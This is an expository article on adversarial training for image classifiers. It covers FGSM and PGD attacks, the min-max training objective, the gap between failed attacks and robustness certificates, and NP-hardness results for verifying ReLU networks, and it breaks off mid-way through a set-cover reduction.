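# Adversarial training as a defence: approximate attacks and the difficulty of certifying robustness

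## Background: adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. It alters each labelled training input slightly, in the most damaging way that an attack algorithm can find against the current network, and then fits the network to the altered copies with their original labels. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it the dominant defence framework there.

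Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed the weakness that adversarial training addresses. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they showed that they could make accurate image networks fail by altering pixels so little that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

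### Classifiers, losses and margins

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, x is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means an error.

The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is computed by converting the network's scores into probabilities and taking the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker who knows the weights can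 instead hold them fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial example only counts if the change is small, so every claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm in which to measure it. Three norms matter most here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as one of the levels 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means that every pixel may move by up to 8 of 255 levels, with no limit on how many pixels move.
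- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It suits attacks that alter a few pixels a lot.

The budgets in common use are not interchangeable. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255 each. An attacker with the ℓ∞ budget can change all of them by 8/255 each. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

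None of these norms closely matches human vision. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this when they adopted the norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and left the search for a better measure to later work. Robustness in one norm also may not carry over to another. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

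### Two forms of the attacker's problem

An attacker can look for the smallest change that causes an error:

> minimise ‖δ‖ over all changes δ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

The solution gives the minimum-norm adversarial example, the misclassified input closest to x. Its distance from x is the true robust radius of x. Alternatively the attacker can fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it:

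> maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In both problems, x + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attack algorithms into two families, one for each problem, and derives both from a single trade-off between increasing the error and keeping the change small.

Whoever can solve one problem exactly can solve the other. If the loss is the negative of the margin, the worst change within ε causes an error whenever any allowed change does. The robust radius can then be found by bisection: if the worst change at ε = 8/255 causes an error, the next value to test is 4/255, and if there is no error there, the next is 6/255. Conversely, anyone who knows the radius knows whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget. Scionis and colleagues use this to define robust accuracy at every ε together,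 as the share of test inputs whose smallest error-causing change is larger than ε. Some algorithms do this bisection while the attack runs. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that shrinks ε whenever the current point fools the network and enlarges it whenever it does not.

With more than two labels, cross-entropy loss tracks classification errors closely but not perfectly. Suppose the correct label gets probability 0.2 and nine others share the rest equally. The model classifies this image correctly, yet the loss is higher than on an image it misclassifies by giving the correct label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.5.

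### The linear case, where both problems are easy

Suppose a classifier with two labels computes the score w·x + b and chooses a label by its sign. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, an attacker lowers a positive score the most by moving every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … is the ℓ1 norm of w. It reaches zero when ε equals |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, so this is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the ℓ∞ norm.

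For any norm, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest shift in the score that a change of size 1 in x can produce. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the general formula in *DeepFool*, along with the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (3, −4) and bias b = −0.6, and the correct label for the input x = (0.7, 0.2) is positive. The classifier's score for x is 2.1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.7.

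| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 | (−0.084, +0.112) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 | (0, +0.175) |

Any larger step in the same direction crosses the boundary. The fixed-budget problem is no harder to solve. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the worst change lowers the score by 0.35 but leaves it positive, which proves that no allowed change alters the classifier's prediction. With a budget of 0.15, the worst change lowers the score to −0.35 and the attack succeeds.

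The effect is much larger for images, which have far more than two coordinates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observed that if the n weights have average size m, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. The paper's linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst-case change with ε = 0.25.

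Linear models are also easy to defend by training against the exact worst case. With labels y = ±1, the worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), an ordinary function of the weights, so training doesn't require a search for bad inputs.

### Where the difficulty begins

A small amount of nonlinearity spoils this. Add to the example one hidden unit of the kind most networks use, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Let the new score be

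> 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.6 − 30·max(0, x₁ − 0.75).

At x = (0.7, 0.2) the new unit is inactive, so the score is still 0.7 and the gradient is still (3, −4). An attacker who relies on that gradient lowers x₁, raises x₂ and reaches the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, as before. But raising both coordinates activates the hidden unit and reaches the boundary at a distance of about 0.071. The attacker cannot learn this from the gradient at x. In this example one can check both directions by hand, but a real network has thousands or millions of such units, and solving either form of the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general.

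Szegedy and colleagues call the exact computation "a hard problem" and use an approximate optimiser instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the network as linear around the current point, take the step that the linear formula gives, and repeat until the label changes. They note that this procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. Both methods are approximate attacks, meaning they may miss an adversarial example that exists or return one that is not the closest.

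### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest approximate attack applies the linear solution once. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each pixel moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss at x. This step is exactly optimal for a linear classifier. For a network, it is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss that it relies on. At ε = 0.25, the attack made an undefended MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner stress that the attack's designers built it to be fast rather than optimal.

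Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. The search usually starts from a random point in the allowed region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of 2 levels each on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, so without clipping, a pixel could have moved by up to 14 levels.

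In the small example with a budget of 0.08, FGSM moves to (0.62, 0.28), where the score is 0.14 and the answer is still correct. The point (0.78, 0.28) also lies within the budget and has a score of −0.28, which is an error. PGD finds it only if the random start puts x₁ above 0.75, where the hidden unit is active. That happens for 3 starts in 16. Restarting the search several times makes PGD more likely to find the error. Mądry and colleagues ran many such restarts on real networks and argue from the results that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients.

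### The min-max objective and the training loop

Researchers began training on adversarial examples almost as soon as they discovered them. Szegedy and colleagues added them to the training set of a small network, but each one required a slow optimisation. FGSM made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which cut their MNIST network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

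Mądry and colleagues then wrote down what such training should aim for:

> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The term in brackets is the inner maximisation, in which the attacker seeks the most harmful change within a fixed budget, given the current weights. The outer minimisation chooses weights for which even the worst allowed change does little harm. If the value in brackets is small enough for a given input, no allowed change to that input can fool the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The formulation was attractive because it specifies a guarantee against every attack within the budget, whereas earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks.

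The loop that people actually run goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels. Gowal and colleagues use 128 at a time.
2. Start each image at a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for a set number of steps, commonly seven to ten. Call the resulting change δ̂.
4. Compute the loss at x + δ̂ with the original label y.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating δ̂ as a constant, and update the weights.
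6. Draw the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the weights have changed.

The search in step 3 accounts for all the computation that adversarial training adds to ordinary training, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes. With ten PGD steps, each update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. Many variants exist, but *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still presents FGSM and PGD as the usual ways to approximate the inner problem.

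Step 5 needs a justification because the worst change itself depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, a small step against the gradient computed at a true maximiser of the inner problem also lowers the maximum if the loss is smooth. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold here, partly because PGD finds only approximate maximisers, and rely on experiments to show that training works anyway. Their larger CIFAR-10 network, trained in the ordinary way, classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the same attack.

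The objective contains the loss at the worst allowed change, but the loop uses the loss at δ̂, the change that the attack found. Gowal and colleagues write an "approximately equal" sign between the two, and Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, say that a tractable attack replaces the optimal one. The loss at δ̂ can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. In the small example with a budget of 0.08, the logistic loss is 0.84 at the worst point but only 0.63 at the FGSM point. Worse, the hidden unit that causes the weakness outputs zero at the FGSM point, so the gradient for its weights is zero and the training step does not change them.

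## What a failed attack shows and what a certificate shows

An attack can miss changes that fool the network, which matters for testing as much as for training. If an attack on a photograph finds no such change within ε = 8/255, either none exists or the attack missed one, and we can't tell which from its output.

### Bounds on the radius and on accuracy

The true robust radius of an input x, written r*, is 0 if the classifier already gets x wrong. Computing r* is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on it.

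A successful attack gives an upper bound on r*, the distance to the nearest misclassified image. If it finds a misclassified image at distance 0.05, then r* ≤ 0.05, even if the attack was a weak one. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size r alters the classifier's correct answer, so r* ≥ r. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so the task is to prove a larger one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, contrast such proofs with CLEVER, an earlier score that estimates the lower bound statistically. CLEVER runs on large networks and came close to the true radius in their experiments, but it isn't a certificate because its estimate can exceed r* without anyone noticing.

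A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It shows only that the classifier is right at the points the attack visited. A seven-step PGD run visits eight points, counting the start. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the allowed region contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

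The same ordering holds for accuracies on a fixed set of test inputs:

> certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The first inequality holds because every input with a valid certificate is robust, and the second holds because every robust input survives every attack within the budget. New proofs can therefore only raise the left-hand figure, and new attacks can only lower the right-hand one.

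Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, obtained all three numbers for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The network classified 95.89% of the test digits correctly under PGD. Their exact solver showed that the true figure was 95.62%, and the best earlier certificate had proved 94.18%. Of the 10,000 test digits, PGD missed adversarial examples for 27, and the earlier certificate failed to cover 144 that were robust. The bounds were further apart on another network, where the solver often reached its limit of 20 minutes per digit and could only place the true accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%.

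Testing on more images does not make up for a weak attack. In ordinary testing, the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and a larger test set makes it more precise. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the average loss under an attack is biased below the worst-case loss, and a larger test set does not remove that bias. They call the difference between the two losses the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Computing the obscurity requires knowing the true worst case, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

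### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network, an input and a budget and outputs "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the two properties that researchers want from it:

- A verifier is sound if the network really is robust whenever the output is "robust".
- A verifier is complete if the output is never "unknown", and if the network really is not robust whenever the output is "not robust".

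They add termination as a separate requirement, since an algorithm that never finishes is useless. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes termination in completeness, which it defines as producing a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares verification to hypothesis testing, where completeness corresponds to no false alarms.

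Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. They construct a larger set that is easier to describe and contains every output the network could produce within the budget. If the larger set contains no error, the network is robust. If it does, the error may lie in the part the verifier added, so the result is "unknown". Complete verifiers work with the exact set of outputs, but Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

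An approximate attack can be either sound or complete, depending on how people interpret its failures. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) treats an attack as a verifier that outputs "robust" when it finds nothing. This verifier is complete, because it cannot find an adversarial example where none exists, but it is unsound, because it also outputs "robust" when it misses one. If the same attack outputs "unknown" when it finds nothing, it becomes sound but incomplete. Much of the confusion about robustness comes from reporting "robust" in a table when the result was "unknown".

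| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attack finds an error at distance d | r* ≤ d |
| An approximate attack finds nothing within ε | no bound on r* |
| A sound verifier proves robustness at ε | r* ≥ ε |
| An incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness at ε | no bound on r* |
| A complete verifier finishes at ε | a proof or an adversarial example |

A certificate covers only one input, one norm and one budget, so high certified accuracy on a test set proves nothing about the next image a user submits. The certificate also applies to the network as a function on exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision with rounding downwards, in which 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They built networks that detect such features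 of the machine they run on and change their predictions accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Attacks on the deployed network don't have this problem, because they find errors in the predictions it actually makes.

### One example against every point

The difference between attacks and certificates comes from the logical form of the two claims:

A classifier is robust at an input x if it classifies x + δ correctly for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and it is not robust if it gets x + δ wrong for at least one such δ.

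A single adversarial example proves that a network is not robust in a given region around an input, and anyone can check it by measuring its distance from the input and running the network once. Proving that the network is robust there requires showing that it classifies every point in the region correctly. A list of correctly classified points proves this only if the list is exhaustive or comes with an argument that covers the remaining points.

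Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that anyone proposing a defence has to show that no attack can succeed, whereas an attacker needs only one way round it. A defence that survives ten attacks may still fail against an eleventh that searches differently.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call an attack exact if it succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists, and heuristic otherwise. If an exact attack fails, that proves no adversarial example exists. An exact attack is therefore a complete verifier, and it takes as long to run as one.

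A heuristic attack's failure can still be evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had them. If an attack succeeds on nearly every vulnerable network of a similar kind, its failure on a new one should raise confidence in that network. But the same failure is very weak evidence if the new network contains a component that makes gradients useless. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on a researcher's judgement about the attack, which can be wrong.

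### Does a low adversarial loss guarantee robustness?

The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues attach to a small adversarial loss rests on an argument that, for a single input, goes as follows.

1. If the cross-entropy loss at a point is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the classifier is right there. The correct label then has a probability above one half, so no other label can beat it.
2. No allowed change produces a higher loss than the worst allowed change.
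3. The loss at the worst allowed change is below ln 2.
4. Therefore the classifier is right for every allowed change.

This is valid, and it extends to averages. Losses are never negative, so if the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over a test set, at most about 10% of the inputs can have a worst-case loss of ln 2 or more. The rest, at least about 90%, are robust.

But the training loop uses the change that PGD found in place of the worst one, so premise 2 becomes the claim that no allowed change produces a higher loss than PGD's. That claim depends on how well PGD searched, and the definition of PGD does not support it. Without it, we can't infer from a low loss at one point that the loss is low at other points.

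An upper bound can safely replace the true maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) state in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* that the value any attack reaches is at most the value of the best attack, which is at most a provable upper bound. If the upper bound is below ln 2, the true maximum is too, and the conclusion follows.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object to the argument on different grounds in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With more than two labels, a correctly classified point can have a higher cross-entropy loss than a misclassified one. If a correctly classified point within the perturbation budget has a higher loss than every misclassified point there, even an exact maximiser of the loss returns a correctly classified point, without revealing an error.

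Their conclusion that using a loss in place of the error rate "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong. A misclassified point always has a loss of at least ln 2, so the guarantee stands wherever the true maximum loss is below ln 2. If an input can be perturbed into a misclassified point, premise 3 fails and the argument promises nothing about that input. They do show that a high maximum loss doesn't establish whether an input can be misclassified. They propose maximising the negative of the margin instead, which removes the mismatch between the loss and the error rate but does not make the attacker's search for the true maximum exact.

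### A network on which the gradient leads the wrong way

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how far an attack's distance can be from the true radius. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), and let the margin be

> m(x) = 2 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 4·ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The input to attack is x = 0 and the budget is ε = 1, so the attacker can move the input anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss in the table is the two-label cross-entropy, ln(1 + exp(−m)).

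| x | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| −6/7 ≈ −0.857 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 |

At x = 0 the second hidden unit is inactive, and the margin falls by 0.5 for each unit moved to the right. FGSM therefore moves right, as does PGD if it starts at 0. Both end at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5 and the classification is still correct. An evaluator would count this input as robust at ε = 1. The loss there is 0.47, which is below ln 2, so anyone who mistook it for the maximum loss would think they had a guarantee of robustness.

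With a larger budget, the same attack first reaches the boundary at x = 2. The nearest boundary point is on the other side, at x = −6/7, so the true radius is about 0.857, less than half the distance the attack found. Moving left from 0 initially raises the margin, so the gradient doesn't indicate an error in that direction. Past −0.5 the second hidden unit becomes active, and the margin falls by 3.5 per unit of x. A certificate for ε = 0.5 is easy to obtain by hand, since the second hidden unit stays at zero throughout that range. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate a similar failure in two dimensions, where the margin bends sharply near x, making the linear approximation useless.

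Random starts help here. If PGD starts at a uniformly random point in [−1, 1], it moves left and finds the error whenever that point is below −0.5, which happens one time in four. Ten independent starts all miss the error about 5.6% of the time.

This remedy can fail when the input has more coordinates. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(a − b) + b, and by repeating this it can find the largest of 20 input coordinates and apply the function m to it. At the input where all 20 are zero, the ℓ∞ radius is still 6/7, because lowering every coordinate by slightly more than that causes an error. But if PGD starts with even one coordinate above −0.5, the largest is also above −0.5, and the gradient pushes it further up. PGD can only succeed if all 20 coordinates start in the lowest quarter of their range, which has probability (1/4)²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. With 100,000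 restarts, the chance of finding the error is about one in 11 million.

Yet someone who has read the network's definition can write down the adversarial example without searching, by setting every coordinate to −1. The network is contrived, so it isn't evidence of how often trained networks have this problem. But it does show that many restarts can fail even when there is an error well inside the budget.

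### Is an adversarial example harmless if nobody can find it?

Undiscovered adversarial examples are practically harmless if the only threat is random noise. In the network with 20 coordinates, the misclassified part of the allowed region is about 1 in 10²³ of its volume, so noise will practically never land there.

Mądry and colleagues adapt the reply to deliberate attackers by proposing security against a "first-order adversary", meaning any attacker who uses only the loss and its gradients with respect to the input. PGD reached similar losses from many random starts, so they expect training against it to protect a network against all gradient attacks. They compare this limit on the attacker to the one in cryptography, where an encryption scheme counts as secure if nobody can break it with a feasible amount of computation, even though an attacker could in principle guess the key.

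The proposal reasonably describes which attacks a network has been built to withstand, but its comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks. Cryptography limits how much an attacker can compute, not which method they use, whereas the first-order notion limits the method. For example, setting 20 coordinates to −1 takes less computation than one gradient step, but it falls outside PGD's search.

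Uesato and colleagues tested real defences with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. It compares the network's scores a small step forwards and backwards along random directions, and averages the results to decide where to move. On PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, SPSA reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% in the original evaluation to below 10%. Adversarial training held up much better, with their bound on accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' method staying at about 47%. This supports the view that PGD training does more than hide errors from gradient-based attacks, though it shows only that one more family of attacks failed.

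Cryptographers have proved for many schemes that breaking the scheme would require solving a specific mathematical problem that experts have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. The difficulty of that problem is an assumption, but one that people can study separately from the scheme. Comparable results exist for some specially designed classifiers. Marro and Lombardi describe work from 2020 in which each input must carry a valid cryptographic signature, which prevents attackers with limited computing power from fooling the model. No such result covers an ordinary image network after adversarial training.

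Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. There is also no proof that limits what a later attacker will find. A deployed network's weights stay fixed while attack methods improve, and anyone with a copy of the weights can search offline for as long as they like. Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to test their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by attacking them in a public challenge.

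## Why finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is intractable

An algorithm that always found the closest adversarial example would show whether one exists within a given distance when PGD fails to find it. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast algorithm can do this for every ReLU network (one whose hidden units compute max(0, z)). Most later work builds on the hardness proof in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The original proof has two gaps, which other researchers have since closed.

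### NP-completeness

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input. They call a problem efficiently solvable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, for example in n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. Exponential functions grow much faster than polynomials, so at n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and n³ is only a million.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find the proof quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each clause contains three literals, and a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables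 makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and P would equal NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3-SAT to a new problem shows that the new problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and therefore "NP-hard".

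For adversarial examples, the yes/no problem is:

> Given a ReLU network, an input x that it classifies correctly and a budget ε, does the network misclassify some point within ε of x?

The true robust radius determines, for every ε, whether an adversarial perturbation of size at most ε exists, so finding the smallest perturbation is at least as hard as answering that yes/no question.

### Writing a logical formula as a network

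Katz and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network needs three parts:

- The negation of x is 1 − x.
- The value of a clause is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has value 1. If all three are 0, the clause has value 0. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would count three times and could hide a false clause elsewhere.
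- The network's output is the sum of the clause values. With n clauses it equals n only if every clause is true.

The formula therefore has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input made of zeros and ones produces the output n. Take the formula

> (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
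| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input (0, 1, 0) satisfies the formula, and the network correctly outputs 3. The last row is a problem because the network accepts fractions. At (½, ½, ½), every literal is ½, so every clause has a literal sum of 1.5 and counts as true. The same happens for any 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not, so the construction also needs a way to force each input close to 0 or 1.

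### Two gaps and their repair

For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression

> max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η),

where η is a very small number, and require its value to lie between 0 and η. They state that an x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement only if it is within η of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that this is false. With η = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, and 0 is an allowed value. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes.

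This breaks the reduction as printed. There are eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each pattern of negations. A formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. But the input (½, ½, ½) passes the device and gives an output of 8, so the network would wrongly indicate that the formula is satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange replace the device with

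> ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and require the result to be 0. The expression equals −x below ½ and x − 1 from ½ upwards, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Every permitted input then consists of zeros and ones, and the rest of the construction works. Katz and colleagues repaired the device in a different way in a longer version of their paper.

The other gap is in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues use the input itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but the input is a list of real numbers, and they give no argument that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, which takes only one bit per ReLU. Once the list fixes each ReLU, the network is linear, so solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time, either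 finds a suitable input or shows that there is none. They also derive the missing limit on the number of digits, since a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial length. Both repairs are sound, so the NP-completeness result stands.

### From logic to adversarial examples

The repaired theorem covers arbitrary linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show that the special case of adversarial examples is hard. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete, and they extend the result to other ℓp norms.

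A small change to a network from Sälzer and Lange shows why. For a formula with n variables, let the margin be

> m(x) = (n − 1)/2 − Σ |xᵢ − ½| + Σ ReLU(1 − s_C).

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses C, where s_C is the sum of the clause's literals. Since |xᵢ − ½| equals ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½), this is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Let every coordinate of the attacked input be ½, and let ε = ½ in ℓ∞, so that each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 1.

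At the starting point the margin is (n − 1)/2, so the classification is correct whenever there are at least two variables. The attacker lowers the margin by moving coordinates towards 0 or 1, but every false clause raises it. At a satisfying assignment the margin is (n − 1)/2 − n/2 = −½, so the point is misclassified. At any other assignment at least one clause is false, which adds at least 1, so the margin is at least ½.

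Fractional values don't help the attacker. Suppose rounding x to the nearest assignment makes some clause false, and the three coordinates in this clause lie a total distance t from their rounded values. These distances reduce the clause's contribution to the margin by at most t but add t to the first sum, so the margin is still at least ½. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the formula above, the margin is 1 at (½, ½, ½), 0.5 at (1, 0, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 1, 0).

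The hardness doesn't depend on the budget being ½, which is much larger than is usual for image attacks. Multiplying the input's difference from the starting point by 100 before applying the network gives an equally hard problem with a budget of 0.005. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is hard over any input region that contains an open set, however small. Sälzer and Lange prove that a closely related verification problem is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

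### Approximating the robust radius

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms whose answers are always within a known factor α of the best one. A verifier of this kind would return a certified radius r such that the distance r* to the nearest adversarial example is between r and αr. With α = 2, a certified radius of 0.1 would mean that the nearest adversarial example is between 0.1 and 0.2 away. An attack with the same guarantee would be equally useful, since dividing the distance it found by α would give a certified radius.

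Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 radius of a ReLU network with n neurons within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Here ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Their result also rules out approximation within any constant factor, such as 2 or 100, because ln n eventually exceeds any constant.

Their reduction starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Given d sets, they build a network as follows:

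1. Each set has one input, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1.
2. Each input feeds a small gadget whose output is positive only if the input exceeds 1 − 1/d.
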